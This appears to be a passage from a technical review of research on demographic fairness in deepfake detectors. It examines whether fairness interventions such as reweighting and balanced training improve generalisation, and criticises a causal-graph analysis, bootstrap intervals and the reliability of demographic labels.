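Comparing pooled AUC with the average within-group AUC, which leaves out comparisons between groups, shows how much this matters in practice. Lu and colleagues report both for nine detectors on four datasets, and the two figures never differ by more than 0.7 points. The small difference is not very informative on Celeb-DF, because most of the images show white men and so most pairs come from a single group. DFDC is a better test because about three-quarters of its pairs compare people from different groups, if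 its real and fake images have a similar mix of groups.

The comparison is imperfect because the average also gives small groups more weight, and the gains and losses from shifted scores may partly cancel. But a difference this small can't account for the larger changes in AUC between detectors. For example, Lu and colleagues found that PG-FDD had a higher pooled AUC than plain Xception on all three unfamiliar datasets, by 3.1 to 5.6 points. Its advantage in average AUC was slightly larger (3.3 to 5.9 points), so in their tests PG-FDD separated real from fake better than Xception within groups.

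FairReL had the largest differences between the two figures and the smallest error-rate gaps. On DFDC, its pooled AUC was 66.34%, about the same as its AUC in the worst group (66.33%) and lower than in the other five groups. This suggests that its scores were still somewhat shifted between groups.

### Trivial fairness

A detector that labels every image as fake has no gap between groups, and one that guesses at random has none beyond chance variation.

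In a 2025 competition on detecting AI-generated faces at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the top two teams achieved nearly perfect fairness by labelling every image as fake. Their accuracy was 50% and their false positive rate was 100%. Entrants trained detectors on the AI-Face collection, and the organisers reserved a set of deepfakes from real incidents for testing (NeurIPS, *The Competition of Fairness in AI Face Detection*). The organisers measured four kinds of gap across six groups, with the threshold fixed at 0.5. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026) published the results in *The Competition of Fairness in AI-generated Face Detection*, and TranSpread's press release *Fairness or folly?* (2026) summarises them.

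The organisers called their evaluation framework "fundamentally broken". They now want teams to report several possible trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, and they want measures that penalise trivial solutions. They also credited the winning entry's success to its training data, its architecture and its use of several altered copies of each test image. That explanation is hard to accept, because labelling every image as fake closes these gaps whatever the data or architecture. The altered copies may have contributed, though, because the team kept the highest score among them, which makes any image more likely to be labelled fake.

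Training can produce the same result unintentionally, as in the failed run by Ezeakunne and colleagues. They penalised differences between groups in the average score of real images, and added a similar penalty for all images. A model can satisfy both penalties by giving every image the same high score. Without a further penalty to stabilise training, this failure occurred in every round, with either 50,000 or 300,000 training images.

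Gaps are harder to interpret when a detector is close to chance. *FairForensics* reports cross-dataset results for 16 detectors trained on GenFace, another collection of generated faces. On FF++, 13 of them had an AUC between 48% and 53%, so they could barely tell real from fake, yet their FPR gaps ranged from 16.8 to 40.3 points. These gaps still matter to the people whose photographs the detectors wrongly flag, but a smaller gap among these 13 can't show that a detector has learned better evidence of forgery.

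On a dataset called DF-1.0, 11 of the 16 detectors had AUCs below chance (50%), and the lowest was 32.0%. That detector usually gave real images higher scores than fakes, so reversing its scores would have given an AUC of 68.0%. A gap between groups is even harder to interpret when a detector does worse than chance.

### The correlation across detectors

Cheng and colleagues give Skew and AUC for 13 existing detectors and for their own method, DAID. We can measure the association with Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the detectors. For each dataset, rank them from lowest to highest Skew and from lowest to highest AUC, and let D be the difference between a detector's two ranks. With n detectors and no ties, the correlation is

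ρ = 1 − 6ΣD² / (n(n² − 1)).

On DFDC, for example, the squared differences add up to 178, so ρ = 1 − 1,068/2,184 = 0.51. Lower Skew means more fairness, so if fairer detectors generalise better, the correlation should be negative. The table gives the results for these detectors and for the eight that Lu and colleagues compared with FairReL.

| Detectors | Fairness measure | Celeb-DF | DFD | DFDC |
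|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, 13 without DAID | Skew | −0.17 | −0.12 | +0.51 |
| The same 13 plus DAID | Skew | −0.34 | −0.30 | +0.21 |
| The same 13 minus the two fairness methods | Skew | −0.41 | −0.35 | +0.36 |
| Lu and colleagues, 8 without FairReL | Summed FPR gap | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.57 |
| Lu and colleagues, 8 without FairReL | Maximum equalised-odds gap | −0.29 | +0.33 | +0.69 |

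The first row, which leaves out DAID, is the least biased summary of Cheng and colleagues' comparison. They designed DAID to do well on both measures, and it has the lowest Skew and the highest AUC on all three datasets, so including it biases the correlations towards the hypothesis. Adding this one method shifts every correlation in that direction by between 0.17 and 0.30, which shows how little information 13 detectors provide.

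None of the correlations in the table is statistically significant. The first row covers 13 detectors, so a correlation there would have to be beyond about ±0.56 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The approximate 95% confidence intervals for that row are −0.66 to 0.42 for Celeb-DF, −0.63 to 0.46 for DFD and −0.06 to 0.83 for DFDC.

Individual detectors show why there is no clear pattern. On Celeb-DF, CADDM and SBI had similar AUCs (81.8% and 79.8%), but CADDM had the lowest Skew of the 13 detectors and SBI had the highest. Cheng and colleagues made a similar point about DFD, where VLFFD had the highest AUC of the 13 but was less fair than UCF, whose AUC was nine points lower.

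The sign also changes with the dataset. On DFDC the correlation is positive in every row, so the less fair detectors tended to have the higher AUC. This is some evidence against a simple positive link between fairness and generalisation, but the rows are not independent, because they use the same dataset and both teams' comparisons include Xception, DAW-FDD and PG-FDD. The correlation also depends on the measure of unfairness. For Lu and colleagues' eight detectors on DFDC, it falls from +0.69 to +0.19 when unfairness is measured by the AUC gap.

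Part of the pattern in Lu and colleagues' data reflects what each method was designed to improve. On all three datasets, the three fairness methods have the smallest summed FPR gaps, and the three methods designed for generalisation have the highest AUCs. A correlation across methods with such different aims is weak evidence of how making one of these detectors fairer would affect its generalisation.

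The lack of a clear correlation doesn't refute Cheng and colleagues. If the true correlation were −0.3, a test with 13 detectors would find it only about one time in six. Confounders could also be hiding a positive effect of fairness, as Cheng and colleagues argue, or equally a negative one.

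## The causal graph and the 2025 estimate of a positive effect

Cheng and colleagues think that confounders hide the benefit of fairness, which could explain a weak correlation across published detectors. They drew a causal graph to decide what to adjust for, then ran an experiment to estimate the effect.

### The four-variable graph

The graph contains four variables:

- F is fairness, either low or high depending on the size of a detector's Skew.
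- A is generalisation, measured by AUC on the test data.
- DD, short for data distribution, is the mix of sensitive attributes such as gender and race.
- MC is model capacity.

The arrow from F to A represents the hypothesis that fairness improves generalisation. DD and MC each have an arrow to both F and A. For example, training data with few Black faces could make a detector both less fair and less accurate on a new population.

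These arrows create two back-door paths, meaning routes between F and A that begin with an arrow pointing into F:

F ← DD → A

F ← MC → A

Either path can make fairness and generalisation correlate even if neither affects the other.

*Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) set out the rules that Cheng and colleagues apply. Pearl points out that the substantive assumptions in a causal diagram are the arrows its author leaves out. The most important omission here is any other common cause of F and A, and the training method is an obvious candidate. For example, randomly compressing and blurring the training images so that the detector can't rely on image quality might make it both fairer and better on new data. That would add a third back-door path, F ← training method → A, which adjusting for DD and MC would not block.

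### The back-door criterion and the adjustment formula

Pearl's back-door criterion determines which variables are enough to adjust for. A set of variables Z satisfies it for the effect of X on Y if:

1. X does not affect any variable in Z, directly or through other variables.
2. Z blocks all the back-door paths between X and Y.

Adjusting for a confounder blocks the path through it. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* explains that the second condition therefore amounts to having no unmeasured confounders.

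In the graph as drawn, DD and MC together meet both conditions. Fairness affects neither, and adjusting for each blocks one of the two paths, so both adjustments are needed. The first condition would fail for a fairness method that changed the size of the network, because the intervention would then partly determine capacity.

If the criterion holds, the effect of setting fairness to a level f is

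P(A | do(F = f)) = Σ P(A | F = f, DD = dd, MC = mc) × P(DD = dd, MC = mc),

where the sum runs over every combination of data distribution and capacity. In words, find how well detectors with fairness f do within each combination, then average the results according to how common each combination is overall. A raw comparison instead weights each combination by how common it is among detectors with that level of fairness, which is how confounding gets in.

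The average causal effect is the difference between the two levels:

ACE = Σ [E(A | F = 1, dd, mc) − E(A | F = 0, dd, mc)] × P(dd, mc).

E means an average. Cheng and colleagues write P in this formula too, but AUC is a number, so the difference has to be between averages. The formula also works only if every combination includes both fair and unfair detectors. If all large networks were unfair, for example, there would be no fair ones to compare them with.

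### How adjustment can reverse a result

Suppose 80 of 100 small models are fair but only 20 of 100 large ones are, and fairness adds two points of AUC at either size.

| | Low fairness | High fairness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models | 60 (20 models) | 62 (80 models) | +2 |
| Large models | 80 (80 models) | 82 (20 models) | +2 |
| Raw average | 76 | 66 | −10 |
| Adjusted average | 70 | 72 | +2 |

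The raw average is (80 × 62 + 20 × 82)/100 = 66 for fair models and (20 × 60 + 80 × 80)/100 = 76 for unfair models, so fair models look ten points worse. Each size makes up half of the total, so the adjusted averages weight small and large models equally, and fair models then score two points higher. The 12-point difference between the raw and adjusted comparisons comes entirely from size, because the share of small models is 60 percentage points higher among fair models, and small models score 20 points lower than large ones.

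This is Simpson's paradox, in which an association changes sign once we split the data by a third variable. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, explains why +2 is the right answer when size is a confounder. If an action raises the chance of an outcome in every subgroup without changing how large the subgroups are, it must also raise that chance overall. The same reasoning applies to the average scores here.

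The same table could support the opposite answer. Suppose researchers made models fair by a procedure that usually shrank them, and chose at random which models to treat. Size would then be a mediator, and −10 would be the correct estimate of the total effect, because shrinking the models would be part of the procedure's effect. The table would be the same in both cases. Pearl adds that adjusting for another variable can reverse an association again, so a result that is positive after adjusting for two variables could reverse after adjusting for a third.

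Confounding can also create a positive association instead of hiding one. In the invented example, the larger models are less fair. But in Cheng and colleagues' comparison, EfficientNet, which they treat as the higher-capacity architecture, had lower Skew than Xception on all three unfamiliar datasets and a higher AUC on two of them. With these two architectures, failing to adjust for capacity would mostly make fairness look more helpful than it is.

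### The experiment

Cheng and colleagues did not apply the formula to published detectors. They trained their own:

- To adjust for DD, they divided the data into the usual six groups by gender and race.
- To adjust for MC, they used Xception as the lower-capacity architecture and EfficientNet as the higher-capacity one.
- For low fairness (F = 0), they trained with ordinary cross-entropy, a standard loss that penalises a detector most for confident mistakes.
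- For high fairness (F = 1), they used the same loss but gave less weight to images from over-represented groups.

Combining two architectures with two losses gives four kinds of detector. Comparing the losses for each architecture and group gives 12 differences in AUC, and the ACE is their weighted average. The ACE was 2.35 points in favour of reweighting, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.86 to 2.80 and a p-value below 0.001.

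The design of Cheng and colleagues' experiment is better than the back-door argument suggests. Pearl's opening example is a study of whether fumigating soil increases oat yields. Farmers choose which plots to fumigate, and their choice depends on last year's worms, so researchers have to adjust for the worms unless they assign the plots at random. Published detectors are like the farmers' plots, because each team chose its own architecture and training method. Cheng and colleagues assigned the loss themselves and used both losses with each architecture, so architecture cannot confound their comparison. In the invented example, making half the models of each size fair would give a raw difference of +2.

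Measuring AUC within each group also prevents shifts in scores between groups from affecting the result, as they would with pooled AUC. So if Cheng and colleagues calculated the outcome as their formula implies, the 2.35-point gain reflects better separation of real images from fakes.

However, the 2.35 points are the effect of reweighting, which may not have worked by making the detectors fairer. The main text does not give the Skew of the four kinds of detector, so readers can't check whether the reweighted ones were fairer. They probably were, because when Cheng and colleagues added reweighting alone to another detector, CADDM, Skew fell on all three unfamiliar datasets, for example from 2.183 to 1.719 on DFDC.

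AUC also rose, by 1.2 points on DFDC, 1.0 on DFD and 1.3 on Celeb-DF, but these gains were smaller than in the main experiment. All three fall below the confidence interval. The interval describes an average over Xception and EfficientNet, so these results don't contradict it, but the size of the benefit seems to depend on the detector.

### What the confidence interval covers

Cheng and colleagues obtained the interval by stratified bootstrap resampling. They drew 1,000 new samples from the existing data, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result for each to see how much it varied. "Stratified" means that they drew each sample separately within each group.

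The paper doesn't state what was resampled to produce the interval, but it was probably test images. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.24 points. For a detector with an AUC near 62%, a standard approximation gives a standard error of 0.23 points on a test set of 30,000 real and 30,000 fake images. The average of two differences between such detectors would have the same standard error if the detectors' errors were independent. The interval is therefore about as wide as we would expect if the random choice of test images were the only source of error.

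If so, the interval measures how much the result might change if the same trained detectors were tested on a different sample of images, but not how much it might change if Cheng and colleagues trained the detectors again. A number called the seed controls random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the images, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce different detectors. The treatment in this experiment is a way of training, so we need to know whether reweighted runs reliably beat ordinary runs. One run of each kind cannot show this, however many test images there are. The main text does not report how many runs there were.

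*Unleashing Vision-Language Semantics for Deepfake Video Detection* (2026) reports results for one detector trained with three different seeds, which gives some idea of how much the seed matters. The detector's AUC on single frames varied by 0.7 points on Celeb-DF, 0.8 on DFD and 1.2 on DFDC, or standard deviations of about 0.4 to 0.6 points.

We can use these figures to widen the interval. If there was one run for each combination of architecture and loss, and the runs varied independently, the estimated ACE would have the same standard deviation as a single run. In the table, we add this variation to the 0.24 points from test images.

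| Standard deviation between training runs | Approximate 95% interval for the ACE |
|---|---|
| 0 (as reported) | 1.9 to 2.8 |
| 0.4 points | 1.4 to 3.3 |
| 0.6 points | 1.1 to 3.6 |
| 1.2 points | about 0 to 4.7 |

The estimate would remain positive unless training noise were about twice as large as it was for that detector on DFDC. Noise that large is possible, because three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well and Xception and EfficientNet may be less stable. Still, the estimate would more likely than not stay positive after retraining, although the published interval overstates its precision.

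Another reason to expect a wider interval is that Cheng and colleagues report their main comparison frame by frame, and frames from the same video look much alike. A thousand frames from ten videos contain far less information than a thousand unrelated photographs. If they treated frames as independent in the bootstrap, the interval was too narrow even for the detectors they had already trained.

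Fairness scores also vary between runs. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reviews earlier work in which fairness varied widely when only the seed changed. In one study it covers, methods for reducing bias in clinical text classifiers gave no statistically significant improvement once the researchers accounted for this randomness. Much of that evidence comes from language models, so the variation may be smaller for deepfake detectors. If it isn't, a reweighted detector could by chance turn out less fair than an ordinary one, and labelling it F = 1 would be a mistake.

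### The test set and the effects within groups

The main text doesn't name the test set, and Cheng and colleagues refer readers to supplementary material for further details of the experiment. The test set was probably not FF++, because ordinary Xception and EfficientNet already scored 97.9% and 98.1% there, which left room for an average gain of only about two points. It was probably one or more of the unfamiliar datasets, as a claim about generalisation requires.

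The choice between these two architectures matters a good deal. Cheng and colleagues' full method, DAID, raised their AUC by between 1.2 points (EfficientNet on DFD) and 4.3 points (Xception on Celeb-DF), a spread more than three times the width of the confidence interval for reweighting.

The choice of test set also determines whose results count. Cheng and colleagues weight each demographic group by its share of the test set, assuming that the test set is a random sample of the people on whom the detector will be used. By Lu and colleagues' counts, white men make up 93% of the images in Celeb-DF but 34% of those in DFDC. On Celeb-DF, a gain of 2.6 points for white men and a loss of 1 point for everyone else would average out at 2.35. An intervention with that result would have helped the largest group at the expense of the others. (The test set can't supply weights for the architectures,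 since an image doesn't have one. Equal weights would be the natural choice.)

Effects for each group and each architecture would settle this, but the main text gives only the average. The separate effects also matter because Cheng and colleagues write that a direct causal relationship can be established if the influence of fairness stays consistent across values of DD and MC. The average effect could be positive even if that influence varied.

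The closest available evidence concerns DAID, not reweighting alone. Cheng and colleagues found that DAID increased AUC in all six groups on DFDC, but the gains were very uneven. They report a 30% increase for Asian men, while DAID's overall gains on DFDC were between 2.5 and 3.1 points for the four architectures they tried.

### Two levels of fairness and the levels in between

After defining the ACE, Cheng and colleagues write the expected AUC at "any fairness level f" as

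μ₀ + f × ACE,

where μ₀ is the AUC under low fairness. For f = 0 and f = 1 this is true by definition. It provides no information about anything in between, because a straight line can always join two points.

Suppose AUC is 70% under ordinary training and 72.35% under reweighting. The formula puts a detector halfway between them at about 71.2%. But the halfway detector could score 74% if a little reweighting helps more than a lot, or AUC might dip to 68% before recovering. Training with several strengths of reweighting would show which is right.

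The formula is even less reliable beyond f = 1, because random guessing is almost perfectly fair but has an AUC of 50%. A detector's AUC depends on how it became fair as well as on how fair it is, and a single variable F cannot represent both.

Cheng and colleagues did test intermediate versions of CADDM, adding the parts of DAID in different combinations. The original detector and the full method bring the total to seven versions, all with the same underlying architecture and training dataset. We can rank them by Skew and AUC, as we did for the 13 published detectors. A negative correlation again means that fairer detectors generalise better.

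| Detectors compared | Celeb-DF | DFD | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 published detectors | −0.17 | −0.12 | +0.51 |
| 7 versions of CADDM | −1.00 | −0.71 | −0.89 |

Cheng and colleagues' hypothesis predicts this pattern, in which a strong link within one architecture disappears when architectures and methods vary. The pattern arguably supports their hypothesis better than the ACE does, because it involves several levels of fairness and they report Skew for each. However, the versions share components that they designed to improve both measures. If each component improved fairness and generalisation separately, the correlations would look the same.

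The order isn't perfect either. One part of DAID makes features similar across groups, and another stops those features from collapsing into a trivial form. With no other parts of DAID in use, adding the second lowered Skew on DFDC from 1.750 to 1.715, but AUC fell from 65.4% to 65.0%. A difference that small could easily be training noise.

### The strong claim, the weak claim and a later test

Cheng and colleagues make the strong claim in their abstract, where they write that controlling for the two confounders "enables improved generalization via fairness interventions". The wording is the same in the July 2025 preprint and the version published at NeurIPS. In their conference slides, they make the more cautious claim that fairness can help "in some cases".

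The experiment supports the cautious version much better. One fairness intervention, applied to two architectures, improved average AUC on an unnamed test set. Subject to the doubts about retraining, this shows that a fairness intervention and better generalisation can go together. The cautious version also fits better with the paper's own comparison of fairness methods. On Celeb-DF, DAW-FDD and PG-FDD both had lower Skew than plain Xception, but their AUCs were 1.4 and 2.6 points lower.

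Brown and Russell have since trained DAID, with mixed results. They used Xception and MobileNetV3-Small, a compact network designed for phones, and compared each with an ordinary version of the same network. In one pair of tests, they trained and tested on OpenForensics, a collection of images with several faces in each. In the other pair, they used FF++ and tested on Face2Face fakes, which the detectors had not seen in training. They measured fairness by adding the largest FPR gap to the largest TPR gap across 14 groups.

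| Test | Architecture | AUC, ordinary | AUC, DAID | Combined gap, ordinary (points) | Combined gap, DAID (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenForensics | Xception | 99.0% | 99.3% | 20.7 | 15.2 |
| OpenForensics | MobileNetV3-Small | 98.5% | 98.8% | 21.6 | 23.7 |
| Unseen Face2Face fakes | Xception | 58.1% | 62.1% | 58.3 | 50.4 |
| Unseen Face2Face fakes | MobileNetV3-Small | 52.4% | 52.3% | 107.4 | 123.8 |

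On the unseen fakes, Xception with DAID was fairer on this measure and its AUC was four points higher, as Cheng and colleagues would predict. But at the fixed threshold of 0.5, its accuracy in the worst-off group fell from 31% to 18%, and eight of the 14 groups did worse than without DAID.

With MobileNetV3-Small, DAID widened the gap and left AUC almost unchanged. DAID failed here, although Cheng and colleagues had found that it helped on every architecture they tried. The result is weaker evidence about whether fairness improves generalisation, because the detector did not become fairer. Its AUC was also so close to chance, with or without DAID, that it had little detection ability for fairness to improve.

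## The distribution of sensitive attributes as a confounder

The mix of genders and races in the training data is a plausible confounder, because it could affect both how fair a detector is and how well it generalises. Cheng and colleagues did not separately vary or adjust for that mix when they estimated that fairness raises AUC by 2.35 points. They adjusted instead for the demographic group of the test images, by comparing detectors within each group. The change they made to increase fairness also altered the training mix.

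### How the training mix could affect both

A detector usually makes more mistakes on a group when it was trained on few examples of it. FF++ has 28 times as many images of white men as of Black women, and Lu and colleagues found that plain Xception wrongly flagged real images of Black women as fake over three times as often as real images of white men. Adding images of Black women should narrow that gap and also raise accuracy on any new dataset in which Black women are common.

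The imbalance is much larger in AI-Face, which has about 485,000 training images of women with medium skin tone, roughly 105 times as many as the 4,600 or so of men with light skin. Group size doesn't fully explain the differences in error rates, though. When Ezeakunne and colleagues compared detectors on AI-Face, the false positive rate was highest for dark-skinned men and women, even though light-skinned men were a much smaller group. EfficientNet-B4's false positive rate ranged from 8.9% to 33.0% across groups.

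A second route is a correlation between group and label, from which a detector can learn a demographic shortcut. Results in *FairForensics* suggest that GenFace contains such a correlation. On test images with GenFace's original mix, detectors that made almost no errors still had a demographic parity gap of about 12.5 points, meaning that they labelled one group fake that much more often than another. Because these detectors flagged almost exactly the fake images, the share of fakes must itself differ between groups by about 12.5 points. On a balanced test set, the same detectors had gaps below one point.

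The third route is the diversity of faces. A group can have many images but few people, since frames from one video show the same face in the same light. More people would give a detector more skin textures and face shapes to learn from. Datasets with varied faces may also have varied cameras and forgery methods, as DFDC does. A detector trained on such a dataset could be both fairer and better on new data without either property causing the other.

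This is a good reason to worry about confounding when detectors have different training data, but it doesn't explain well why there is no clear correlation among the 13 existing detectors that Cheng and colleagues compared. They used FF++ as the training set, so the mix of sensitive attributes was roughly the same for all 13, apart from methods that reweight images or make their own fakes. Because the mix varied so little, it can't have hidden much of a correlation.

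### Three meanings of "data distribution"

Cheng and colleagues define the data distribution as the distribution of sensitive attributes. That could refer to three different things:

| Meaning | What it describes | Its role in their experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Training mix | The data a detector learned from | The same images throughout, but reweighting changed how much each group counted |
| Test mix | The data used to evaluate a detector | Supplied the weights for averaging the results |
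| An image's group | One test image | Defined the six groups within which they compared detectors |

The proposed confounder is the mix of groups in the training data, which can affect both a detector's group gap and its AUC. The group of a single test image can't affect the gap, because the gap compares all the groups.

Comparing detectors within groups doesn't remove confounding by the training mix. Suppose one detector learned from a large, varied set of faces and another from a small, narrow set:

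| | Varied training data | Narrow training data | Difference in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Minority group | 80% | 65% | 15 points |

The first detector is fairer and has a higher AUC in both groups. If the majority makes up 80% of the test set, the weighted average difference is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11 points. All 11 points would be counted as an effect of fairness, even if the better training data caused the entire difference.

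Cheng and colleagues avoided this mistake by using the same training images for both kinds of detector. Their division into groups has the more modest benefit of giving an average effect for a population with a known mix. With separate results for each group, anyone could recalculate that average for another population.

Their design can't show whether fairness would help as much after training on a different population. Testing this would require training a fairer and a less fair detector on each of several datasets with different population mixes.

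### Reweighting as both treatment and confounder

Cheng and colleagues use reweighting in two incompatible ways. In their experiment, reweighting is the treatment, because they label the reweighted detectors as having high fairness. In their description of the full method, DAID, reweighting is a way to neutralise confounding by the data distribution.

In DAID, the weight of an image is

w = 1 / (share of images with that gender × share of images with that race).

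With the FF++ counts from Lu and colleagues, an image of a Black woman gets a weight of 1/(0.534 × 0.034) = 55, about 21 times the weight of an image of a white man, which is 1/(0.466 × 0.827) = 2.6. The next table shows the effect on the whole dataset.

| Group | Share of images | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 41.4% | 18.0% |
| White women | 41.4% | 15.7% |
| Asian women | 10.6% | 23.9% |
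| Asian men | 3.3% | 8.5% |
| Black men | 1.9% | 20.5% |
| Black women | 1.5% | 13.5% |

The groups don't end up equal, because the formula uses the frequencies of gender and race separately instead of the frequency of each combination. Asian men get the least weight because most of the Asian faces in FF++ are women's. The experiment used what Cheng and colleagues call a simple resampling strategy, so its exact weights may have differed, but the purpose was the same.

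Reweighting thus changes how much each group contributes to what the detector learns, without adding any new faces. It also makes training depend heavily on a few images, so a weighted average over this dataset is about as noisy as an ordinary average over 23% as many images.

The causal graph should therefore include reweighting and the effective mix as separate variables:

reweighting → effective training mix → fairness → generalisation

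effective training mix → generalisation

In this graph, reweighting can improve generalisation by making the detector fairer, or directly by changing the mix of sensitive attributes in training. In the second case, the detector might learn more about forgeries on rare faces, whether or not the gap between groups shrinks. The 2.35-point estimate combines both effects.

The effective mix mediates the effect of reweighting, but it confounds the effect of fairness. To isolate the effect of fairness, we would have to hold the mix constant. But reweighting works only by changing the mix, so holding it constant would leave no difference between the two kinds of detector.

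If all six groups had the same number of training images, every image would have the same weight, so reweighted training would be identical to ordinary training and the treatment would have no effect. The effect of reweighting therefore has to vary with the training mix. Cheng and colleagues say that a direct causal relationship requires the influence of fairness to be consistent across data distributions. The effect of fairness itself might still be constant, but this experiment can't test whether it is.

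Their tests on the detector CADDM give some idea of which route matters. One version used the loss that makes features similar across groups, without reweighting. Its Skew fell on all three unfamiliar datasets, and its AUC rose by 1.6 points on DFDC, 0.8 on DFD and 1.8 on Celeb-DF. These gains are about as large as those from reweighting alone, so detectors can apparently become fairer and generalise better without deliberately changing the mix of groups. However, the loss also trains the network to represent fakes of different people similarly, which might improve detection directly.

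The other result is that reweighting raised AUC by about the same amount on Celeb-DF, where almost all the faces are white, as on DFD and DFDC. By the calculation above, reweighting cuts the weight of white faces from 83% to 34%. If it helped only by teaching the detector more about rare groups, the gain should have been much smaller on Celeb-DF. Perhaps it made the detector learn more general signs of forgery, which would fit Cheng and colleagues' hypothesis, but gains this small could also be training noise.

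### Experiments that change the training mix

Balancing the training data often narrows group gaps, but there is little good evidence that it improves generalisation.

*FairForensics* has the largest comparison. It divides GenFace into eight groups by sex, age (under 30, or 30 and over) and race (white or non-white). The balanced training set has 3,212 real and 3,212 fake images from each group, or 51,392 in total. The unbalanced set is the same size but keeps GenFace's original mix of groups. *FairForensics* trains each of 13 detectors once on each set and uses two test sets, one balanced and one with the original mix.

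The next table shows eight of the detectors. In each cell, the first figure is from unbalanced training and the second from balanced training.

| Detector | Equalised-odds gap, balanced test set (points) | AUC, balanced test set (%) | FPR gap, original-mix test set (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 3.10 → 1.60 | 99.99 → 99.98 | 0.27 → 0.34 |
| ResNet | 2.24 → 0.43 | 99.98 → 99.99 | 0.12 → 0.02 |
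| ViT | 3.74 → 2.88 | 89.95 → 88.92 | 2.23 → 2.19 |
| CLIP | 4.81 → 2.35 | 99.82 → 99.84 | 1.31 → 2.31 |
| MFCLIP | 0.44 → 0.75 | 99.91 → 99.95 | 0.92 → 0.84 |
| ForensicsAdapter | 0.53 → 0.85 | 100 → 100 | 0.25 → 0.17 |
| DAW-FDD | 3.21 → 3.21 | 95.76 → 95.07 | 1.60 → 1.89 |
| PG-FDD | 0.23 → 0.21 | 98.85 → 98.01 | 0.16 → 0.39 |

On the balanced test set, balanced training reduced the equalised-odds gap for nine of the 13 detectors, left it unchanged for two and increased it for two. On the test set with the original mix, balanced training reduced the FPR gap for only five detectors, increased it for seven and left it unchanged for one. So whether balanced training made a detector fairer depended on the measure and the test set.

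Many of these differences are also tiny. The balanced test set has 468 real images per group, so one extra false alarm raises a group's FPR by 0.21 points. *FairForensics* cites ForensicsAdapter as an example of improvement because its FPR gap on this test set fell from 0.43 to 0.21 points, a drop equivalent to about one image.

Balanced training did not improve detection on GenFace. AUC on the balanced test set rose by at most 0.04 points for any detector and fell by 0.2 to 1.0 points for four, three of which were fairness methods. Most detectors already had an AUC near 100%, which left almost no room for improvement.

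The test on unfamiliar data is more relevant. *FairForensics* reports that detectors trained on the balanced set generally did better on FF++, Celeb-DF, DFDC and DF-1.0. This supports the idea that the training mix affects generalisation. But even after balanced training, the median AUC on each dataset was only between 46% and 52%, which is roughly chance, so the improvement is weak evidence that the detectors learned better signs of forgery. Balancing GenFace also both changes the group sizes and removes the correlation between group and label, and either could explain the improvement.

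Ezeakunne and colleagues tested balanced sampling, which shows the detector each group equally often, on its own by training Xception with and without it on 50,000 images from AI-Face. With balanced sampling, the maximum equalised-odds gap fell from 17.2 to 14.3 points and AUC fell from 98.2% to 98.0%. Their full method reduced the gap to 6.5 points, so most of the reduction came from its other parts. None of their tests used an unfamiliar dataset.

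Balanced sampling does not make a rare group more diverse either. In their full-scale training run, with 300,000 images in each of 15 passes, equal sampling would show each image of a light-skinned man about 160 times on average, but each image of a woman with medium skin tone only once or twice. A detector could start memorising the rare group's images instead of learning from them.

Lu and colleagues looked at how the mix of groups in the training data changes a network's internal features. They took a network pretrained on general images and trained it further to detect deepfakes, once with balanced groups and once with unbalanced ones. They plotted the average features of each group on the DFDC dataset, using only the part of the network that the further training had changed. These averages started close together. Balanced training moved them moderately apart, and unbalanced training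 moved them much further.

This suggests that an unbalanced mix increases the differences in how a network treats groups, which could produce unequal error rates. Lu and colleagues give no AUC for the two versions, so it's unclear whether the imbalance also harms detection on new data. Their detector, FairReL, also trains on balanced batches, so part of its advantage over other detectors may come from the balancing.

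Synthetic images can also be used to balance a dataset. In *Data-Driven Fairness Generalization for Deepfake Detection*, Ezeakunne, Eze and Liu (2024) made fakes by blending real photographs with slightly altered copies of themselves. Making one such fake for every real image would give every group the same share of fakes, which would remove any correlation between group and label. It would not equalise the groups' sizes, because each group would double. They describe their final dataset as balanced in both respects, which would also require equal numbers of real images from each group.

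They report better fairness on unfamiliar datasets than earlier methods achieved, but the experiment can't show that balancing was the reason, because they also trained the network to recognise each person's demographic group, penalised differences in accuracy between groups, and used an optimiser designed to improve generalisation. The test was also easier than usual. They took real images from FF++, DFDC and Celeb-DF but made the fakes with their own blending technique, so the people and cameras changed between datasets while the forgery method stayed the same.

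### Errors in demographic labels

Even a well-designed experiment on the training mix would depend on the demographic labels, and software assigned many of them. If the labels are wrong, balancing or stratifying by them removes only part of the confounding and leaves what statisticians call residual confounding.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 images show people from group B and the rest show group A, and that the software mislabels 5% of each group. It correctly labels 475 of group B's images, but it also labels 475 of group A's images as B. Half of the images labelled B are therefore wrong, even though the software is 95% accurate. If researchers then give the two labelled groups equal weight, the images that actually show group B get about 25% of the total weight instead of 50%.

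The same errors hide unfairness. If the detector's FPR is 5% for group A and 15% for group B, the measured rates will be about 5% and 10%, so the gap will look half as large as it is. The problem is worst for rare groups, because even a low error rate among the majority can produce as many false members as real ones.

Labelling errors that depend on the image can be more misleading than random ones. AI-Face's skin-tone labels depend on the colours in the image, so a light-skinned face in a dim photograph could get a dark label. If dim photographs are also harder to classify, the detector will seem to do worse on dark skin even if skin tone has no effect. Lighting might explain part of the high false positive rate for dark-skinned groups on AI-Face, but nobody seems to have tested this.

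Demographic labels may also be less accurate for fakes than for real images. Lin and colleagues rejected existing gender and age software for AI-Face partly because its developers had mostly trained it on real faces, and it worked poorly on generated ones. However, they also trained their replacement on photographs of real people. They designed it to cope better with unfamiliar images, but if it still mislabels more fakes than real images, it could create a false correlation between demographic group and whether an image is real or fake.

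Even accurate labels would not cover every attribute. Cheng and colleagues divide people by gender and race but not by age. In AI-Face, the share of children ranges from 1.3% to 9.2% across the six groups defined by gender and skin tone, and the share of middle-aged people from 10.7% to 35.5%. Giving those six groups equal weight can therefore leave ages unbalanced or make the imbalance worse. Broad categories can also hide imbalances. The balanced version of GenFace has equal numbers of white and non-white faces, but the non-white half could consist mostly of one population.

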